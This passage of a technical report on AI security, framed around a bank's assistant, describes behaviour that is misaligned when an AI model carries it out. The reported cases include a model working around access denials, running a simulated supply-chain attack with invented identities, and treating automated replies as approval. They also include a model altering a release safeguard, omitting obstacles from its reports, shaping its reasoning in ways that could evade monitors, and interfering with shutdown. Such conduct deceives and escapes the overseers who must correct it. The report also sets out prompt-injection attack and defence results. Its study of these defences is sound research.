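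One kind of defence keeps the single channel and trains the model to rank what arrives through it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the order that OpenAI uses: system, developer, user, tool. (Fetched documents count as tool output.) The model should work down the list and obey each instruction only if it is compatible with those above it. If B is the set of replies still allowed and C the set that satisfies the next instruction:

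new B = B ∩ C, if any reply is in both sets; otherwise B stays as it is

If the bank forbids the assistant to reveal its fraud threshold and a customer asks for it, the two instructions conflict, so the assistant should ignore the customer's request. A merchant's note asking the assistant to freeze the card is a harder case. If the bank and the customer have said nothing about freezing cards, the note doesn't conflict with their instructions, and the rule, taken literally, allows the assistant to follow it. To prevent this, the bank would have to state in advance that fetched text can't request actions.

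Guo and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, on conflicts of this kind. A second model wrote low-ranking messages, tried them on GPT-5-Mini and revised them, while a short program checked whether each reply still obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. The share of replies that obeyed it rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the share of chat comparisons that the model won against an older one fell from 71% to 66%.

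This is a real improvement, but about one in eight of the human attacks still worked. Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, in which planted text succeeded against a coding agent 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once software labels a piece of text as privileged, the training itself gives that text more influence. Some attackers forge the labels for this reason.

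### Detecting hostile text

A detector reads each email or web page before the agent does, and either stops the agent or removes the suspicious part. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared several detectors on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without a defence, the agent completed 83% of its tasks when nobody attacked, and 58% of attacks succeeded. A classifier that scans tool output reduced attack success to 8%, but its false alarms reduced completed tasks to 41%. With their own Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites each tool result to leave out anything suspicious, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 74% of its tasks.

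Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the perfect score as a sign that the test was too easy, so they wrote a harder sequence of attacks for the Slack setting. The sequence starts with AgentDojo's own attacks, then disguises the planted text as trustworthy background information, and finally has a language model revise that text using feedback from the defence. Attack success rose from zero to 30% against the Sanitizer, and from 8% to 75.5% against PromptArmor, a rival that also uses a language model to find and delete injections. Nasr and colleagues likewise broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Because the same people built the Sanitizer and the attacks on it, a determined outsider may well succeed more than 30% of the time.

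AgentDojo also had flaws that understated how many tasks agents could complete under attack. In some tasks, the planted text overwrote the bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could succeed. After repairing such flaws, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that undefended GPT-4o completed 72% of tasks under attack instead of 61%.

An attack that consists only of a false statement contains no command for a detector to recognise. Zhang and colleagues tested the filter in the DRIFT system, which removes suspected injections from tool output. Direct commands got past the filter and succeeded in 2.4% of cases, compared with 12.1% for false claims about current facts, such as a buyer's refund total. More training on hostile commands would probably not close this gap, because the buyer's sentence about the refund would be legitimate in the order record.

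### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Designers can also limit what a model can do once planted text has fooled it. The best-known example is CaMeL, published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that it uses two models. The planning model writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't change the program.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to pay a plumber's invoice that is in her email:

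1. The planning model sees her request but not the invoice. It writes a program: find the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, make the payment.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the two values. It has no access to tools.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its origin, in this case an outsider's email.
4. Before the payment, the software checks the labels against the bank's policy. The policy might say that an account number from an email needs the customer's approval.

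If the invoice also tells the assistant to freeze the card, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and no model that reads the invoice can add one. This is guaranteed if the software has no bugs and its labels are right. The invoice can still contain a false account number, and whether the program can use that number depends on the policy.

The reduction in completed tasks varies widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite a published result in which CaMeL, using the older GPT-4o, completed 54% of tasks when there was no attack.

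CaMeL protects actions but not the text that people read, so a poisoned document can still lead to a misleading summary. Its designers also showed that information can leak through side channels. For instance, an attacker who can make the program stop with an error may learn something from whether it stopped. The protection also fails if an agent treats a message from another agent as if its own user had written it. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an attacker plants text in a database, and a second agent's planning model receives the text directly, so the text can change that agent's program.

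### Adaptive tests of system designs

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that most of the evidence for CaMeL and similar designs came from fixed attacks, as it once had for detectors. They then tested an adaptive attack on one of these designs, Progent, in which a program checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules for each task and may loosen them as results come in. The attack targeted this model by presenting the malicious action as a routine step.

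Without a defence, 25.8% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, 4.2% of the original attacks and 2.6% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attackers is weak. The agent ran on a small 7-billion-parameter model, the test covered only eight tasks in each of three settings, and the disguise may have made the planted text less effective against the agent itself. The work has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a company that builds security tools on the same approach.

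Narisetty and colleagues report that they did not test attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, attacks that use only tools the rules already allow, or CaMeL itself under their procedure.

Zhang and colleagues have since supplied evidence on attacks through permitted tools. In their 90 cases, which include the refund dispute, the attacker generally changes a detail of an action that the task requires anyway. They tested five models with seven defences, including these:

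| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT's filter | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent hardly helped, because a rule that allows refunds usually also allows refunds for the wrong amount. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks because its policies required the amount to come from a trusted field. But it completed fewer than one task in seven, and an attacker has few chances to inflate a refund if the agent rarely gets as far as issuing one. Zhang and colleagues wrote the CaMeL policies themselves, so other policies might block fewer legitimate tasks. They also didn't adapt their attacks to Progent or CaMeL, which leaves the other two gaps open.

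In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents, with attacks planted in text such as file names and error messages. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Their adaptations of Progent and a CaMeL-style check produced no distinguishable reduction in that rate, and they limit this finding to those adaptations. Such checks are hard to apply to a command line because reading a file, deleting it and sending it to a stranger all go through the same tool.

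Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. This applies Biba's rule to individual values instead of the whole agent, and a bank can enforce part of it in ordinary software. If the refund tool looks up the amount in the order record instead of accepting one from the model, the buyer's false total can't change the payment, even if it misleads the model.

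## Controllability and the means to steer, stop and take over a system

Permission checks limit what a misled assistant can do, but the bank's staff must also be able to stop it, correct it or take over its work. Writers use "controllability" for this in different senses. In control theory, a system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other. Engineers usually mean that an outside agent can intervene in a running system in time. AI researchers also ask whether a system's own goals incline it to accept correction, which they often call corrigibility. A car that goes exactly where it is steered is controllable in the first sense, but not in the second if its driver is asleep.

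### Which states the inputs can reach

The textbook case in control theory is a linear system, whose state x changes at each step like this:

next x = A x + B u

Here u is the input, A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes how the input affects the state. If the state consists of n numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. This means the inputs can push the state in every direction, either directly or through later steps.

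A cart's state, for example, can be its position and speed. At each step, the current speed is added to the position and the input is added to the speed. If the cart starts at rest at position 0, an input of 5 gives it a speed of 5. On the next step it rolls to position 5, and an input of −5 brings it to rest there. In the test, B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1) point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the cart can reach any position and speed. If a second cart had no motor, no input could move it, and the pair would fail the test.

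Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied this idea to language models. The text so far is the state, and a short added prompt is the input. A token is reachable if some prompt of at most k tokens makes it the model's most probable next token. With prompts of up to ten tokens, the actual next token in a Wikipedia passage was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens the model rated most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. The experiment covered only the next token, on models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about steering a model through a long task.

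Controllability in control theory also doesn't depend on who supplies the input. If ten well-chosen tokens can steer the bank's assistant into almost any state, a merchant could put them in the reference field of a payment. For security, the bank's staff must be able to steer the assistant into safe states, and strangers must not be able to steer it into dangerous ones.

### Observing and intervening

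ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, addresses this by defining a controller as an authorised human or another external agent. It gives two conditions for controllability:

- The system can represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and doing so changes its state.

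The bank's assistant might have states such as "answering", "waiting for approval", "releasing a payment" and "halted". ISO/IEC recommend defining states that qualified people can observe and that last long enough to test. They also concede that developers can't determine all the possible outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so it may always have states that nobody has identified. The specification classes uncertain states as unsafe. This is a sensible default, because if the staff can't tell what the assistant is doing with a payment, they should treat the payment as at risk.

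A system can fail without becoming unsafe. In the specification's example, a model wrongly predicts that a loan applicant won't repay and blocks the loan. The applicant might consider this harmful, but the lender still controls the system. A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. The cause may be a broken connection, a lack of resources or a security failure.

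Control points are the places in a system's interface where a controller can act, such as a switch or a software function. The span of control is the subset of these points that serves a particular purpose. For example, the span of control for stopping a bank's assistant from moving money could include one control that halts the model and another that withdraws its access to the payment tool. The second is more dependable because it works even if the model fails to follow an instruction to stop.

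In a transfer of control, one controller hands control points to another. One disengages and the other engages, possibly with a confirmation. If an automated monitor hands a suspicious chat to an employee, for example, the monitor must stay engaged until the employee has taken over, and the employee needs to know whether the assistant has already released the payment. ISO/IEC warn that either controller may be uncertain during a transfer and ask designers to reduce that uncertainty.

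Controlling a system also takes time, energy and other resources, and it affects the system's surroundings. Halting the assistant leaves customers waiting, and halting it halfway through a transfer could take money out of one account without adding it to another. The bank can prevent incomplete transfers by making each one atomic, which means the software completes either all of it or none of it. However, stopping the assistant doesn't recover money that a thief has already withdrawn.

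The specification calls for verification and validation of these controls, including functional and non-functional tests. The bank could issue the stop command in every known state and check what happens, then repeat the test under heavy load and time it. An intervention succeeds only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time until serious harm

The specification calls for control transfers within "reasonable" limits, so the bank has to set its own numbers. An incident on 20 September 2026 gives an idea of the times involved. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Most of the delay came after the alert, and an agent that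 acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in two and a half hours.

### Measuring whether drivers can take over

Car engineers have measured human intervention for much longer. ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, classifies a hazardous situation by how many drivers or other people involved could act to avoid the harm:

| Class | Description | Share who can usually avoid harm |
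|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine this class with the severity of the possible harm and how often the situation occurs to decide how strict the safety requirements must be. The class depends on the driver and the situation as well as the car, so a sudden pull on the steering might be C1 on an empty road and C3 beside a lorry.

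If 29 randomly chosen drivers all cope with a simulated fault, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers would. Showing with the same confidence that at least 99% would cope takes 299 drivers with no failures. Small driver studies can therefore support a claim of C2, but rarely one of C1.

In a partly automated car, the driver first has to notice a request to take over. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found a mean take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, the car covers 90 metres in that time. Some drivers take much longer than average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. When they had nothing else to do, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6. When they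 were reading, the median rose to about 6 seconds.

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because many of the studies in the meta-analysis used urgent situations, in which drivers hurry. A car that gives five seconds' warning would suit the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment but leave many others too little time. A driver with a hand on the wheel may still lack proper control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation ended. A person may also be present but not watching, like the safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of a test car in Tempe, Arizona.

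An employee who takes over a chat from the bank's assistant faces a similar delay, because reading the history takes longer than pressing a button. The bank should therefore time the whole task, up to a correct decision about the payment, and look at the times of its slowest employees as well as the average time.

### Learning without avoiding interruption

A system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being stopped, even if its developers never intended this. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside for a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it in. These interruptions make trips outside less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

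Suppose fetching a box earns 10, sorting earns 7 and an interrupted trip earns nothing. With half its trips interrupted, the robot earns an average of 5 by going out. Whether it learns to stay in depends on the learning rule:

- Q-learning values going out according to the best action available next. Fetching the box is still worth 10, so the robot keeps going out.
- Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that the robot actually takes next. Half the time that is the forced stop, so the value of going out falls to 5 and the robot stays in.

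Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They prove that Q-learning already has this property, and that Sarsa has it after a small change, provided the agent keeps exploring and the interruptions leave it enough opportunity to learn.

The proof rules out one incentive to avoid the switch, but it doesn't show that the agent has any reason to keep the switch working or to report that it is broken. The result concerns long-run behaviour, so it offers little assurance if a single mistake during learning could be disastrous. Developers train language models by other methods, and a model whose training text describes off switches could reason about one without ever having been interrupted.

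### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) looks for conditions under which a machine has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to maximise U, the action's value to the human, but is uncertain about U. Switching off has a value of 0.

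Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 with equal chance. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1

If it defers to a human who knows the value and always decides correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one:

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than acting. In general, if the human always decides correctly, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. If the robot is certain about U, deferring gains nothing.

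A human who decides wrongly with probability e allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e:

½ × 10 × (1 − e) + ½ × (−8) × e = 5 − 9e

This is more than 1 only while e is below 4/9, or about 44%. That seems generous, but the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
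|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right has no reason to defer to a person who is wrong 2% of the time. If its confidence is justified, it is right not to defer, because human vetoes would do more harm than good. But the robot may be confident because its designers gave it the wrong assumptions about what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that such mistakes can remove the robot's incentive to accept shutdown. In this game, the robot therefore has the least reason to defer when it is both confident and wrong, which is when people most need to be able to switch it off.

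The game also assumes that the robot wants what is best for the human, which nobody knows how to guarantee by training. Asking the human has no drawbacks in the game, whereas a bank's employee takes time to answer and a customer may lose patience. The game also assumes that the robot knows who is at the switch. In deployment, a thief could pose as the bank's security team and easily disable a system that accepted every instruction to stop, or hijack one that accepted every correction.

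Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examine adjusting a system's rewards so that it values being shut down exactly as much as continuing. The system then has no reason to prevent or provoke shutdown, but it also has no reason to protect the shutdown switch from damage. They conclude that no known proposal meets all their requirements. In experiments, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, though the results depend heavily on the instructions and the setting.

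### Whether human overseers notice errors

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act counts a bank's model for judging individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts models that detect financial fraud.

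ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight. But even a working stop button is useless if nobody notices when to press it. Article 14 reflects this by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

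| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

If an overseer in the off-switch game made errors at the inexperienced radiologists' rates, wrongly stopping 20% of good actions and wrongly allowing 80% of bad ones, deferring would be worth ½ × 10 × 0.8 − ½ × 8 × 0.8 = 0.8, slightly less than acting without oversight. At the very experienced group's rates, deferring would be worth about 1.9. The comparison is rough because the radiologists were choosing among several categories, not approving or stopping an action. It does show that adding a human can make decisions worse, and that an overseer's overall accuracy is a poor guide if most of the machine's suggestions are right.

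Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also warned that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame to the person overseeing it. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and show that the planned oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. The bank could follow this advice by slipping known errors into the cases its staff review and counting how many they catch. It could then estimate e for its own staff, which it can't do from a signed statement that "a human reviews every decision".

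### Tests of staying within scope

An overseer has less to catch if the system stays within its authorised task. Testers measure this by giving an agent a task, placing something useful but forbidden within reach, and counting how often the agent uses it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's September 2026 flagship model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several such tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the new model before release, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results.

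| What the agent did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning such as "access denied" | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

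The newer model is much better at staying within scope on OpenAI's tests but much worse on AISI's. OpenAI developed the planted-target test, which used extremely hard hacking exercises, after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI says it didn't train the model on that test, although training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

AISI also set difficult hacking exercises, but in its simulation, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. In a supply-chain attack, the agent corrupts software that others use to reach them through it. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, built trust with legitimate contributions and then submitted malicious code. OpenAI's classifiers, which should block such activity in the released product, were switched off. AISI counted completed attacks,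 so its figure reflects skill as well as willingness. A weaker model might try just as often and fail, which may explain part of the gap between the two models but doesn't make Astra's result any less serious.

Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to go out of scope. In AISI results that OpenAI published on 3 September, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate is about 12%, well below the later 29.2%, so the set-up or the way of counting matters. A precise statement of scope is an easy and useful control, but it isn't sufficient by itself, because at two failures in 500, a company running 10,000 similar tasks would still expect about 40.

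OpenAI report that Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, whereas the two older models in AISI's test never asked. But when an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for example because it thought the action harmless. In the terms of the off-switch game, the robot asked the human and then decided for itself. The bank's software should accept approval only from a verified person and block the action until it has that approval.

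The main objection to AISI's result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacked only because it knew no real system was involved, the test would overstate the danger. But a model's belief that nothing is real is weak protection for anybody else, because the belief can be wrong. OpenAI also note that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going out of scope. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI describes such a problem in its own tests that summer, when agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

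An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, so OpenAI's zeros could be too favourable. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation closer to normal work. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a user asked for an emergency change, for example, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed releases only from reviewed code. These rates are very low, but the monitor could count only the misbehaviour it recognised.

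### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitors of this kind often read a model's hidden reasoning, which gives a controller some view of the system's state, the first of ISO/IEC's conditions. That view is getting worse. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was generally less informative about misbehaviour than its predecessor's. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was also better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

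OpenAI calls a model's ability to shape its own reasoning at will "chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability". A high score is bad because the model holds the control and could use it to hide its intentions from a monitor. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to, so it doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted. Still, a bank that relies on reading an agent's reasoning should also watch its tool calls, because the agent can't move money without them.

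### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also did worse at telling users what it had and hadn't done. The decision involved a trade-off, according to Mint, because OpenAI wanted a model that would persist when a task became difficult, but persistence can also lead an agent to look for ways around a restriction.

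Press accounts give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short. OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release shows that a developer can make staying in scope a condition for release, and that a new version isn't necessarily better at this than the last. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and reward the right behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

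Nearly two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. This restriction controls a model from outside, so it works whatever the model's goals are, as long as the barrier holds. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If the bank's assistant did this after a failed transfer, the staff might not learn that they needed to take over.

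## How the four properties support and obstruct one another

Protecting one security property can strengthen or weaken the others. Researchers have proved some of these effects and measured others, but they infer the conflicts involving controllability by reasoning about who can use a control.

### Stability as a shared idea

A procedure is stable if a small change in its input can cause only a small change in its output. Differential privacy requires training to be stable, while robustness requires the trained model to be stable when its input, such as a payment or an image, changes slightly.

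Stable training also limits poisoning. Leaving aside the small allowance δ, if one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, then k records can multiply it by at most e^(kε):

P(bad model, with k poisoned records) ≤ e^(kε) × P(bad model, with clean data)

Suppose ε = 0.1, and training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a classifier that misses a particular fraud. Ten poisoned records can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. This bound is proven, so it covers every poisoning attack, but it weakens quickly as ε or the number of poisoned records grows. With ε = 2, as in VaultGemma, the bound for ten records is a factor of about 485 million, which places no limit on the attack. A guarantee can therefore give useful privacy for one record but none of this protection against 250 planted documents.

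The experimental evidence is mixed. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) cites studies in which private training made poisoning harder, but also a study that attributed the improvement to particular noise and clipping settings.

Voting can serve both purposes too. Papernot describes PATE, which protects privacy with the same arrangement as Deep Partition Aggregation, in which each person's record influences only one voter. PATE also adds noise to the vote count, so the result reveals little about any single vote.

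In 2019, Lecuyer and colleagues applied the mathematics of differential privacy to a model's input, producing an early smoothing certificate. They treated the pixels of an image as if they were the records and added enough noise to make the prediction differentially private for changes up to a chosen size. Such a change can then lower the leading class's average score by at most a factor of e^ε and raise another's by at most the same factor. Ignoring δ again, the leading class stays ahead if:

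leading score > e^(2ε) × next score

For ε = 0.5, the leading score has to be at least about 2.72 times the next one. Scores of 0.8 for "fraud" and 0.2 for "honest" differ by a factor of four, so no change of the chosen size can reverse the answer.

However, stable training doesn't guarantee a stable model. Duddu and colleagues report that private training can leave records closer to the boundary between classes, where a smaller change flips the answer. It can also mask gradients, so the model only looks robust. Another study they cite found that private training can produce robust models with suitable settings.

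### Adversarial training and privacy

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared undefended image classifiers with models trained using six defences. They measured membership advantage, which is twice the amount by which an attack's accuracy exceeds 50%. It was up to 4.5 times as high for robust models as for undefended ones on a face dataset, up to 2 times on a clothing dataset and up to 3.5 times on CIFAR-10.

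The likely cause is that the defence is meant to keep predictions stable around every input, but the model can be trained only on the available records. One robust CIFAR-10 model classified 99% of its training images and 87% of its test images correctly. The ordinary model scored 100% and 95%. An attacker who guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly would identify 99% of the robust model's training records but wrongly flag 87% of other records, an advantage of 12 percentage points. The same attack on the ordinary model has an advantage of 5 points. Song and colleagues developed stronger attacks that also used the model's response to adversarially altered versions of a record.

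The 2019 figures rely on average attack accuracy, which doesn't show whether an attacker can identify anyone with confidence. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, 2026) found that even the strong LiRA attack becomes less effective when developers take ordinary steps against overfitting and the attacker has to set thresholds without the target's data. Overfitting, which means doing much better on training data than on new data, probably explains much of the robust models' extra leakage, so the same steps might reduce that too.

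In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) later studied a different kind of attack, which reconstructs training images. On a collection of face photographs, adapting the attack increased leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. With these adaptations, leakage closely tracked robustness across recent defences and standard training methods. The conflict therefore looks real, but the factor of 4.5 is a poor guide to its size in a current system.

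### Other side effects of defences

Duddu and colleagues survey seven defences and eight risks. They conjecture that most side effects come from overfitting and memorisation, which they measure for a record as:

memorisation = P(correct answer, with the record in training) − P(correct answer, without it)

If a model gets an unusual payment right 90% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, the payment's memorisation score is the difference, 0.6. A defence that increases such differences gives a membership attacker more evidence about whether a particular payment was in the training data.

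| Defence | Main purpose | Possible side effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Robustness | Easier copying of the model and reconstruction of its data | Experiments |
| Removing outliers | Integrity of training data | Other records become easier to identify | Experiments |
| Watermarking | Proof of ownership | Model must remain able to learn planted behaviour | How most schemes work |
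| Explaining decisions | Human understanding | Easier copying, membership inference and evasion | Experiments |

Removing outliers from the training data can expose other records because the retrained model memorises different ones. Explanations help an overseer check a decision, but they also show an attacker which changes to the input would alter the decision. Robustness can make stolen models harder to trace, because some owners identify copies by adversarial examples that fool both the original and the copy.

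Protecting integrity can also protect confidentiality. In experiments the survey cites, attackers added mislabelled records to the training data, which made privacy attacks more successful without reducing the model's accuracy. A bank that keeps such records out therefore protects its customers' privacy as well as its classifier's predictions.

Duddu and colleagues predict a defence's untested side effects by looking for factors that the defence and the risk share. For example, adversarial training increases the difference between a model's responses to training records and to new ones, which helps membership inference. It also moves most records away from the boundary between classes, which hinders membership inference. An expert has to judge which factor matters more. The method's predictions match most published results, but this is a weak test because the factors come from much the same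 literature. The survey lists 14 of its 56 combinations of defence and risk as unexplored, and it has no category for human control.

### Control, correction and secrecy

Any channel through which staff can stop or update an assistant is also one that an attacker can try to use. Requiring two keys, held by different employees, reduces this danger but makes legitimate control less certain. Suppose five employees hold stop keys. Each has a 60% chance of being reachable within a minute, and each key has a 1% chance of having fallen into a thief's hands, all independently:

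| Keys needed | Chance that staff can stop the assistant within a minute | Chance that a thief can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.0% | 4.9% |
| Two | 91.3% | 0.1% |

The bank might let any one keyholder stop the assistant but require two to update it, because an unwanted stop might interrupt service for a few hours, while a malicious update could cost customers their savings.

Resistance to tampering can obstruct correction. Suppose a bank detects fraud by a vote among 100 classifiers, and adding any 25 training examples can't change the result. If the vote wrongly blocks payments to a charity, adding 25 correctly labelled payments won't fix the error, because the training procedure can't distinguish corrections from attacks. The bank could correct the error with a rule in ordinary software, but it would then have to protect that rule from unauthorized changes.

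Keeping a model's weights secret makes it harder for outsiders to check its integrity, because they can only query the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that queries alone can't rule out a backdoor. Deleting a customer's records protects her privacy, but it could remove the evidence that a gang had used her account to poison the classifier.

Publishing the weights wouldn't solve the problem. Vassilev and colleagues warn that users may be unable to find vulnerabilities in weights as they often can in open-source code. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, calls weights "meaningless to scan", which seems too strong, since an expert might find some kinds of backdoor by examining them. A developer could limit the risk of theft by letting auditors examine the weights on its own machines. The auditors would also need to compare hashes to confirm that the model they examined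 is the one in use.

### Comparing defences on a Pareto plot

Because defences have side effects, Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring several properties of each new defence and comparing defences on a Pareto plot, where each axis shows one property and each point is a defence. One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the defences that no other dominates.

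Suppose the bank tests three ways of training its fraud classifier:

| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Members identified at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 4% |
| B | 60% | 2% |
| C | 58% | 3% |

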